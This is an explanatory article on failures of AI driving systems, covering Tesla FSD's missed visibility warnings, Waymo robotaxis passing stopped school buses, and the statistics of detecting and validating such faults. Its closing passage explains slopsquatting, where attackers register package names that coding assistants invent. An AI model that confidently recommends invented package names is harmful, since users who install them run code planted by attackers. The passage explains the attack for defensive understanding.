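Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software steers, brakes and accelerates on most roads, including city streets. According to the owner's manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, neural networks use images from cameras around the car to model its surroundings and choose a path. If glare from low sun obscures the cameras' view, the driver may have only a few seconds to notice and take over.

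TechSpot explains that FSD is a Level 2 system on the car industry's scale of automation, so the person behind the wheel is responsible even while the software is driving. A cabin camera monitors whether the driver's eyes are on the road and their hands are free. If the driver keeps looking away, FSD escalates its warnings and eventually switches off for the rest of the trip.

Tesla's software has a function that should detect when glare, fog or dust has made images from the outward-facing cameras unreliable, and warn the driver early enough to respond. The cabin camera cannot detect this loss of visibility. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), calls the function the degradation detection system. Tesla introduced it in 2021, when it began replacing a combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone.

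### The conditions FSD is designed for

A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed to work in. It usually covers road type, area, speed, weather and time of day. The domain can be narrow, such as dry motorways in daylight, and the system can be built not to start outside it.

Drivers can use FSD in a wide range of conditions, but not all of its limits are clear. The manual sets some firm limits, such as a maximum speed and a requirement that the headlights be on or set to automatic. For weather, Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* warns that rain, snow, direct sun and fog "can significantly degrade performance", but it does not tell drivers to keep the system off in these conditions. A driver can therefore use FSD in fog without knowing how well it works there.

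Tesla's public statements have been less cautious. The company wrote on X that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, lists both statements among 15 examples of the company's publicity and asks whether each one is accurate.

The same letter asks Tesla to sort reduced-visibility conditions into four groups: those that weaken the system's ability to find a path, those it recognises and drives through, those it recognises and responds to by handing control to the driver, and those it cannot recognise. The last group is the most dangerous, because nothing alerts the software or the driver that the car has left the conditions it can handle.

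### The federal investigation

On 28 November 2023, a Tesla Model Y using FSD hit and killed Johna Story, 71, at high speed on a highway near Rimrock, Arizona. Low sun had already caused other cars to crash there, and she had got out of her vehicle to help direct traffic. Her death was the first known pedestrian death linked to Tesla's automation, according to TTNews' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*. Fortune (2024) identifies the car as a 2021 model.

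NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2024, citing this crash and three others in which a Tesla had entered an area of glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD switched on. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) listed about 2.4 million vehicles under investigation and described the possible defect as a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which it must complete before it can seek a recall. The case now covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, and investigators are examining six more recent incidents. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) now describes the alleged defect more specifically, as a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver.

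In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's responses included further crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, FSD gave a late warning or none, and it lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the Arizona crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. The agency's concerns cover both the original and updated versions of the system.

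Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate for glare or fog from the nine crashes, because the number of miles driven in those conditions is not public. Nine is a small number compared with the nearly 10 billion miles that, according to MarketBeat, the fleet had driven with FSD by April 2026, but that total covers all conditions. Tesla also told NHTSA that it could not identify all relevant crashes uniformly because of limits in its data and labelling, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

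The nine crashes also don't establish that FSD is worse than people in glare. Human drivers had crashed at the same spot in Arizona minutes before. The evidence is stronger that the warnings came too late or not at all. This matters because Tesla's safety case depends on a driver who can step in.

### Tesla's position and the state of the case

Tesla's manual makes the driver responsible for staying alert and knowing the system's limits. Tesla described a "direct photon-counting" method on an earnings call in April 2025 and said it eliminates the loss of performance in glare. A year later, according to MarketBeat, Musk told investors that Tesla "did change the cameras some months ago" and that the filings refer to older vehicles. TTNews took the company to mean that it had changed the cameras on the older cars. The difference matters to owners of those cars. NHTSA has asked which hardware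 and software versions have the photon-counting feature.

NHTSA made 24 requests in its letter of 2 July 2026. In one, it asked for the detection system's true and false positives and negatives, which would allow it to calculate the system's sensitivity. In another, it asked how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view and then to alert the driver. A third request concerned an internal Tesla document entitled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

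Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a recall, a closure or a new finding. On 2 July NHTSA had closed a separate investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

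Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD on 21 November 2026 and claims that drivers need to make a critical intervention 25 times less often. Faisal (2026) notes in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* that Tesla has not published the underlying rate. The news site Electrek estimates one critical intervention per 50,000 miles. That figure is an average over all conditions. If half of the interventions occurred in the 1% of miles with the worst visibility, the rate in those miles would be one per 1,000 miles.

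### Handing over when an error is likely

A system that is weak in some conditions can still be safe if it recognises them in time and abstains, which for a car means handing over to the driver. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, worked out when a system should abstain. If a handover would prevent the error, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is greater than the harm from a handover divided by the harm from an error. If an error is 100 times as harmful as a handover, that threshold is 1%.

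But a system that abstains more often handles fewer cases. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) let an image classifier reject the photographs it was least sure about. They could guarantee, with very high confidence, that its five best guesses included the right label for at least 98% of the photographs it accepted, but it accepted only about 60% of all photographs.

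Suppose a car drives 100,000 short stretches of road, 1,000 of them in glare, fog or dust, and its software has the error rates from the first section's example, 50.5% in those conditions and 0.5% elsewhere. Without a detector, the software makes 505 errors in the 1,000 stretches and 495 in the other 99,000, so its overall error rate is 1.0%.

A detector that recognises 80% of the degraded stretches and raises a false alarm on 1% of the clear ones would hand over 800 degraded stretches and 990 clear ones, so 55% of its 1,790 warnings would be false. The software would still handle 200 degraded stretches, with 101 errors, and 98,010 clear ones, with 490 errors. Its error rate on these stretches would fall to 591 / 98,210, or 0.6%.

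The false warnings are acceptable under Chow's rule because about 23% of the stretches handed over would have contained an error, far above the 1% threshold. The table compares this detector with two other settings, whose figures are also invented.

| Detector setting | Degraded stretches recognised | False alarms on clear stretches | Share of driving the software keeps | Error rate on that share | Warnings that are false |
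|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.00% | – |
| Slow to warn | 50% | 0.1% | 99.4% | 0.75% | 17% |
| Middle | 80% | 1% | 98.2% | 0.60% | 55% |
| Quick to warn | 95% | 10% | 89.2% | 0.53% | 91% |

Each step towards more warnings avoids fewer errors per extra handover. The slow setting produces about 2.4 handovers for each error it avoids. Moving from the middle setting to the quick one adds about 75 handovers for each further error avoided. A driver who gets so many needless warnings will probably start to ignore them, as hospital staff did with sepsis alerts. NHTSA has asked Tesla about this trade-off, including how missed detections changed when the company tried to reduce false braking in poor visibility.

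The software drives no better in glare that a detector fails to recognise. In the middle setting, it still errs on half of the 200 degraded stretches that the detector misses. The table's error rates are also correct only if every correct warning arrives in time. If half of the warnings come too late for the driver to act, there are another 202 errors and the error rate rises to about 0.8%, which removes half of the benefit. A test that recorded only whether the detector had responded would still count a late warning as a success.

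### Conformal prediction and its average guarantee

A system needs a reliable measure of its own uncertainty to decide when to hand over control. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, is a popular way to get one. It turns a model's single prediction into a range, or a set of possible labels, that contains the truth with a chosen probability. It works with any model, but a bad model produces ranges too wide to be useful.

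Suppose a car's software estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead, and its developer wants a range that contains the true distance 90% of the time. The most common version of the method has four steps.

1. Collect 99 test cases that played no part in training, with the true distance known for each.
2. Calculate the size of the software's error in each case.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th, say 4 metres.
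4. On the road, report each estimate plus or minus that amount, so that an estimate of 60 metres becomes a range of 56 to 64 metres.

The method works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the 99 test cases, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The chance that it is among the smallest 90 is therefore 90%, whatever the pattern of errors. For n test cases and a permitted miss rate α, the developer takes the error whose rank, counting from the smallest, is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. The share of ranges that contain the truth is called coverage.

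A car could use such ranges to decide when to abstain. The software would slow down or hand control to the driver if the range was too wide to choose a safe speed, or if a set of labels included both "shadow" and "pedestrian". The simple recipe above can't do this, because it gives every estimate the same 4 metres. Refined versions scale the range to the model's estimate of how difficult the image is.

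The 90% is an average over possible sets of test cases and over all the conditions in which people drive. With only 99 test cases, the true coverage of a particular system can easily be three percentage points higher or lower. More test cases reduce that variation, but more data of the same kind doesn't reduce the differences between driving conditions. If coverage is 90.5% on the 99% of driving that is clear and only 40% in glare, the average is still 90%. The developer has kept the promise even though the range is wrong 60% of the time in glare.

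The guarantee also holds only if driving conditions resemble those used for calibration. A car calibrated on summer driving will encounter more low sun in December, and its average coverage will then drop below 90% even if the software hasn't changed.

### Why no method can cover every condition

A better guarantee would be 90% coverage in every condition separately, including glare at each angle and fog of each density. In *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference*, Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani (2021) examined whether any method can provide this without making assumptions about the data. Earlier work had already shown that when conditions vary continuously, as brightness does, only infinitely wide ranges can meet the guarantee exactly. The test cases will almost certainly not include a given exact level of brightness, so without assumptions, the errors at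 that level could be of any size.

Barber and colleagues therefore tried a weaker guarantee, 90% coverage in every group of conditions that makes up at least 1% of driving. A crude way to achieve this is to miss the truth in at most 0.1% of all cases. Even if every miss falls within the same 1% of driving, the miss rate there is at most 0.1 / 1, or 10%. However, this requires a range wide enough for 99.9% average coverage, which takes at least 999 test cases and may be uselessly wide in clear weather. Barber and colleagues proved that no assumption-free method can do essentially better.

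Their result still allows a developer to guarantee coverage in conditions named in advance, but not in conditions that nobody thought of. A developer who collects a separate set of test cases in glare, and follows the four steps on those alone, gets 90% coverage in glare. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2025) extends the idea to overlapping groups, such as low sun, wet roads and both together.

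Even for glare, the method requires enough labelled examples and a way to detect glare while the car is driving. The guarantee for glare therefore depends on the detector whose failures NHTSA is investigating. The agency has asked Tesla how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust it used to train and test that detector.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Researchers have tried to build detectors that recognise any input unlike the training data, including conditions nobody anticipated. The simplest uses the model's confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that classifiers tend to be less confident about unfamiliar images and about those they get wrong. This tendency is useful but unreliable, because a network can be highly confident about an image unlike any it was trained on.

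Another approach is to train a second model to estimate how probable an image is, but this can fail. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) trained such models on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those in their training data. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang and colleagues (2022) proved that no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably without restrictions on what those inputs may be.

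*Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin et al., 2023) argues that a safety monitor should be judged by whether it catches the model's errors, not by whether it detects unfamiliar images, since a model may handle some unfamiliar images well and fail on familiar ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li et al., 2025) makes the related criticism that many detectors measure how uncertain a classifier is, or how unusual its internal features look, rather than whether the input comes from a different distribution from the training data.

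Glare is common, so Tesla must have many images of it, but it is still dangerous because it removes information. If the sun washes out a stopped car, the software may mistake the image for an ordinary one of an empty road. Confidence scores help little, because the software assigns them only to objects it detects. This kind of failure fits the crashes in which FSD never detected the vehicle ahead.

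A second type of sensor could reveal such a gap. Radar is largely unaffected by sunlight and works much better than a camera in fog and dust, so a radar echo from a road that looks empty to the camera is a reason to slow down. Radar would be an independent check in the sense used earlier, unlike a detector that examines the same camera images. Musk has argued that two sensors create a new difficulty, because the software must decide which to rely on when they disagree. Radar can also produce false alarms, for example from bridges and road signs. These are real drawbacks, but the software can warn the driver whenever the sensors disagree, without settling which is right.

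### How much warning a driver needs

The driver is FSD's last safeguard, whether or not the detector works. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took 2.7 seconds on average to respond to a request to take over or a hazard. They were slower when holding a phone or tablet, and faster when the warning included a sound or vibration than when it was only visual. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of how the changes affect drivers.

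The simulator study *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) found that drivers under no time pressure took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control. The median was about 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and 6 seconds for those who were reading. A system that allowed only the median time would leave the slower half of drivers with too little.

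Drivers also need time to regain full control after they take hold of the wheel. Gold and colleagues (2013), in *"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?*, compared warnings given five and seven seconds before an obstacle. Drivers given five seconds reacted sooner but handled the situation worse than those given seven. Merat and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to Manual*, found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

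Most of these studies allowed drivers to take their attention off the road, which Tesla forbids. Drivers who are watching the road should respond faster, but they can still crash. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a very reliable driving system on a test track. After about half an hour, the car approached a stationary object that the system would not avoid. Twenty-one of them (28%) hit it, although they had been told about the system's limits, because they had come to expect the car to avoid it. Most of the 21 had their eyes on the object, so a cabin camera would have classified many of them as attentive.

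From the circumstances of the nine Tesla crashes, NHTSA similarly suspects that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they needed to intervene. The agency has raised concerns about driver attention with Tesla before. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes how an investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, led to a recall of every model equipped with it in December 2023.

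At 105 km/h (65 mph), a car travels 79 metres during a 2.7-second response, and hard braking on a dry road takes about another 61 metres. The driver therefore needs a warning at least 140 metres before the hazard, or about 240 metres with a six-second response. In fog that limits the view to 100 metres, no camera can see the hazard that early, so the system has to warn the driver about the fog itself, before any hazard appears.

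The software can also slow the car down. With a view of 100 metres, a driver who responds in 2.7 seconds can stop in time from about 83 km/h, and one who needs six seconds can do so from about 51 km/h. If the car reduced its speed as soon as its view shortened, even a driver who responds slowly would have a chance to stop, and a false alarm would delay the trip slightly instead of causing a sudden handover.

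## Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses

A Tesla driver can correct the software's mistake if they notice it in time, but Waymo's robotaxis have no driver. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, carries passengers in several US cities. Its cars have Level 4 automation, so within set areas and conditions the software must handle every situation itself, including its own failures. Since September 2025, Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven past school buses that had stopped for children.

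### Why a stopped bus allows so few errors

When an American school bus stops to pick up or drop off children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. Texas, like other states, requires drivers to stop and stay stopped while the signals are on. A driver who waits needlessly loses perhaps a minute, but one who passes the bus could hit a child crossing in front of it, who may be hidden from view until she steps into the next lane.

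If passing a bus illegally does 1,000 times as much harm on average as a needless wait, the rule from the first section gives a threshold of 1 / 1,001 for the probability that the signals are on. The car should therefore wait unless it is at least 99.9% certain that they are off.

Waymo told regulators that its cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus, but that helps only once a child is visible. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said the car detected her immediately and braked from about 27 km/h (17 mph) to under 10 km/h before it hit her (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). Waymo told NHTSA that her injuries were minor. The crash did not involve a school bus, but a child who steps out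 from behind one gives a car just as little time to react.

### From a video in Atlanta to a recall

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and past the extended stop arm on the other side. A local television station broadcast a video, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA noted that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week and judged it likely that similar incidents had already happened.

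The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded many cases of Waymo cars passing its stopped buses, because the buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles. In November it listed 19 incidents since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week by the district's count, according to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*. In one, a car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

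Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to software that the company released on 20 August and deployed widely in mid-September. Its cars already had a feature that stops them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. As a result, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting at a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. The report links the fault to 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

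Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, disputes this account in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. He points out that in many of the videos the car never visibly stopped or slowed, so a fault that makes a waiting car set off too early can't be the whole explanation.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2025 | Waymo starts installing a fix and assures the Austin district that updates are in place |
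| 5 to 20 November | The district records five more violations |
| 17 November | Waymo finishes installing the fix |
| 1 December | A Waymo car passes another bus in Austin |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Two more incidents; the district's total reaches 24 |

The district's lawyer cited the five November violations as proof that the updates were not working, according to TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those cars may not have had the fix yet, which weakens that evidence. The violation on 1 December, recorded in the AI Incident Database, is stronger evidence because every car had the fix by then. The recall formally registered the November fix and added no new software, so the cars in the January incidents already had the fix too.

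### A wrong answer from a remote worker

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a Waymo car with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students in Austin. The road had two lanes in each direction and no divider, and the weather was clear. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car had passed, the worker answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

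This account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The NTSB investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot order a recall. It has not yet determined the cause, despite the School Bus Fleet headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026).

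The worker's answer was wrong, but Waymo had also designed a system in which one wrong answer could send a correctly stopped car past a bus. Suppose the software estimates a 50% chance that the signals are on, and remote workers get such questions wrong 2% of the time. After a worker answers "No", there is still a 2% chance that the signals are on. That is about 20 times the 0.1% threshold above, so the car should keep waiting.

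A second worker who also answered "No" would reduce the chance to 0.04%, which is low enough, but only if the two workers' errors were independent. If both see the same unclear video, they will probably make the same mistake. A simpler rule would let remote workers keep a car waiting at a school bus but not release it while the software still detects a possible signal. A month before this incident, NHTSA had asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) what criteria its software and remote workers used to decide that a car could proceed.

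### What regulators have found since

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its original investigation with a recall query, which examines whether a recall solved the problem. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is confidential.

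"Most" is hard to interpret without the total. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and much more time has passed since. Most incidents could therefore have happened after the fix even if it made each encounter with a bus considerably safer. The later incidents do show that the fix was incomplete or that the cars had a second fault.

Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and police can issue a citation only if a camera records the violation or a witness sees it. Most of the reports come from Austin, where buses have cameras.

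The NTSB had published no final report by early December 2026. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected one to take 12 to 24 months. Waymo's vehicles have also failed to follow other temporary instructions on the road. In late November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

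### A very good crash record

Waymo's overall safety record is nevertheless impressive. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table compares how many crashes they had with how many Waymo would expect average human drivers to have over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
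| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | about 93 | about 7 | 93% |

The figures for human drivers come from police reports. Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and also adjusts the any-injury figure for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that aren't reported to the police. These corrections are imperfect, but they would have to be badly wrong to explain differences this large.

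Waymo's own researchers, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), wrote the most recent peer-reviewed version that Waymo cites, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It covers 56.7 million miles and divides crashes into 11 types. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers did.

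### Why both records can be true

The figures count only crashes, so a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't affect them. Even crashes at buses would change them little. If five of the illegal passes had each injured a child, Waymo's injury crashes would rise from about 183 to 188, and the reduction in injury crashes would still round to 82%. The reduction in pedestrian injuries would fall from 93% to about 87%, which is still large.

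We also can't tell from an average crash rate whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers around stopped school buses. In Koopman's rough comparison, Waymo had 24 recorded violations with about 200 cars in Austin, or 12 for every 100 cars. The district had issued more than 7,000 violations in total, nearly all to human drivers, which he puts at roughly one for every 100 cars. He concludes that Waymo may be about ten times worse.

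That probably overstates the difference, because a robotaxi drives much more than a private car. NHTSA's estimates of two million miles a week and 2,000 vehicles imply 1,000 miles a week for each car, four or five times as far as a typical American car travels. Adjusting for distance reduces the gap to roughly a factor of two.

Waymo said in December 2025 that its fix had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Checking either claim requires knowing how many times Waymo's cars have encountered a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked for that number the same month, but it is not public.

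Koopman's other comparison is stronger. About 98% of drivers who received a violation in Austin during the first semester did not receive a second. Waymo's cars all run the same software, so they are more like one driver who has committed the same offence 24 times.

### How many clean encounters a claim needs

To show with 95% confidence that its cars wrongly pass fewer than one stopped school bus in 10,000, Waymo would need about 30,000 independent encounters without an error. By the calculation in the first section, known as the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the error rate after n such encounters is about 3/n.

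A single error makes the test considerably longer.

| Errors seen in n encounters | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Encounters needed to show less than 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 105,000 |

A system that is good enough can also fail the test. If its true error rate is one in 30,000, a third of the target rate, it has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 encounters without an error.

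How long this takes depends on the size of the fleet. If each car met one stopped bus per school day, Austin's 200 cars would need 150 school days, most of a school year, and the 3,067 recalled cars would need about ten. But at one error in 10,000 encounters, the larger fleet would illegally pass a bus about every three school days, so even this target may be too lenient.

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), from the research organisation RAND. It calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by that rate is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 40 km/h (25 mph) would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

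The 275 million miles assumes a fleet with no deaths. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, Kalra and Paddock calculated that the cars would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate would need to include nearly 100 deaths. The death rate for human drivers also changes from year to year. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of 1.34 per 100 million miles for 2022, which would lower the 275 million miles to about 224 million.

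Waymo's cars had driven close to 275 million miles by the end of June 2026 and must have passed that distance soon afterwards. Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes a constant death rate over the whole distance, but Waymo has changed its software many times in those miles.

### When new software resets the count

Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, a month before a software release introduced the school bus fault. According to Waymo, the feature that keeps cars from blocking buses had not caused this behaviour before. Any clean encounters with school buses before August were therefore evidence only about the earlier software.

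The strictest response is to start again from zero after every release. For a company that updates its software often, that would make it almost impossible to prove a low error rate, and it would discard useful evidence, since most updates leave most behaviour unchanged. A compromise is to give old encounters partial weight. If neither the old nor the new software has made an error, the upper limit becomes about:

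3 / (new encounters + w × old encounters)

The weight w measures how relevant the old evidence is, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the old version had 40,000 clean encounters and w were 0.5, those would count as 20,000, and the new version would need only 10,000 of its own to reach 30,000.

It is hard to choose how much weight to give the old evidence. For behaviour where an error could kill a child, it is safer to give it little weight until the new version has passed tests of that behaviour. In August 2025, an engineer might have mistakenly given the old evidence a high weight because the update changed how the software predicts the movements of other road users, not the rules for school buses.

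### What simulation and staged tests can add

Simulators can produce thousands of encounters with school buses overnight, but they test only the parts of the system they include. *TeraSim* (2025) describes about 6,000 simulated tests of Autoware, an open-source driving program, which gave an estimated crash rate of about four per 1,000 miles, roughly 2,000 times the human rate. The simulator could therefore reveal bad driving. However, the researchers gave Autoware the correct position of every object and the correct colour of every traffic light, so they tested how it planned its movements but not whether it could recognise what was around it.

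A similar simulation with school buses might have revealed Waymo's August fault if it had included the new prediction software. It would not have shown that a car could fail to detect a stop arm in low sun, or that a remote worker could give the wrong answer.

Staged tests with real cars and buses let engineers repeat a difficult case, such as a bus at dusk, without putting a child at risk. Waymo worked with the Austin district on tests to learn more about the lighting patterns of stop arms, according to School Bus Fleet. If Waymo ran 1,000 tests with the same bus in the same car park, they would not be independent trials, and applying the rule of three to them as if they were would give a far too optimistic limit on the failure rate.

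Both methods are best at finding faults and checking that old ones have not returned. For example, Waymo could replay every recorded violation in a simulator before each release. Passing such tests is weaker evidence that the cars will be safe on the road. According to its recall report, Waymo installed the November fix "following successful validation", but the violations continued.

### Pausing, avoiding buses or fixing the software

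The Austin district wanted Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo refused. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told Axios that the cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers did, but he also said the company's "behavior should be better". Vishay Nihalani, a Waymo product director, told Good Morning America that people should not expect perfection.

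A pause would have prevented violations during those hours, but it would also lead to more injury crashes if people drove instead. At 1,000 miles a week each, Waymo's 200 cars in Austin would cover about 49,000 miles a week in the hours the district named. Waymo reports 0.52 injury crashes per million miles in Austin, against 3.25 for human drivers. At those rates, replacing Waymo's miles with human driving would add one injury crash about every seven and a half weeks, while the pause would prevent about 11 illegal passes in the same period.

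A simple count of injuries favours Waymo, because the pause is worthwhile only if more than about one illegal pass in 11 would hurt someone, and none of the reported ones did. But the count gives a passenger's sore neck the same weight as a child's death. It also assumes that people would drive every mile the robotaxis gave up, including the miles robotaxis drive without passengers.

Koopman rejects this kind of trade. He argues that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in each situation, and that a good record elsewhere does not excuse breaking a clear law. He says Waymo should exclude stopped school buses from its operational design domain, the conditions in which its cars are designed to work, until the cars can handle them.

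Instead of pausing fully, Waymo could route its cars away from active bus stops, or treat every stopped school bus as if its signals were on. Koopman notes that school districts publish bus stops with estimated times, and that Austin has had an app for tracking its buses since 2016. A bus's live location would also be an independent check, because it does not depend on what the car's cameras detect. Timetables are less reliable, since buses run late and some routes change. A map of one district's buses would not cover those of private schools.

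Waymo has restricted its service in response to other faults. After its cars drove into standing water on faster roads, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a remedy, according to NHTSA (2026). After cars entered closed construction zones, it restricted freeway driving. Avoiding school buses is harder because they use ordinary streets throughout the city, but their routes and hours are far more predictable than floods are.

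Waymo eventually has to fix the software, because no other remedy lets the cars drive normally near buses. It could test a fix during school hours with trained safety drivers behind the wheel, as Koopman suggests. If a car starts to pass a bus, the driver can brake to protect the children, and Waymo can still record the error. By the earlier estimate, 200 such cars would need most of a school year to collect 30,000 encounters, so Waymo would have to use more cars or accept a looser limit at first.

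## Coding assistants that invent software packages

Attackers can profit when an AI coding assistant recommends a software package that does not exist, as in the first section's example. By contrast, nobody benefits from a Waymo car's mistakes at school buses, so nobody tries to cause them.

A package is a bundle of ready-made code for a common job, such as reading a spreadsheet or drawing a chart. Programmers download packages from public registries. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports about 857,000 names on PyPI, the registry for the programming language Python, and about 4.2 million on npm, the one for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can publish on either registry, and neither reviews a newcomer's first upload. A programmer installs a package by typing a short command with its exact name. The package can run its own code as soon as it arrives.

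### How an invented name becomes dangerous

A language model writes a package name piece by piece, and likely pieces can add up to a name that no package has. Joseph Spracklen, a cybersecurity researcher, explained in Communications of the ACM's *Nonsense and Malicious Packages* that a model can reach a point where no next piece would complete a real name. If it does not express uncertainty, it finishes the name anyway. Most of the invented names are not misspellings. Of the 76,489 invented Python names that Spracklen's team examined, only 13% were within two characters of a real one, while 9% matched real JavaScript packages.

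At first the mistake is harmless, because the installation command fails and the programmer looks for another package. Once someone registers the invented name, the same command succeeds and runs whatever code the new owner has put there. The model's error rate hasn't changed, but the programmer no longer sees an error message that reveals the mistake.

Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security described the attack in 2023. It became known as slopsquatting, a name Seth Larson suggested in a conversation that Nesbitt (2025) recounts in *Slopsquatting meets Dependency Confusion*. "Slop" is slang for careless AI output.

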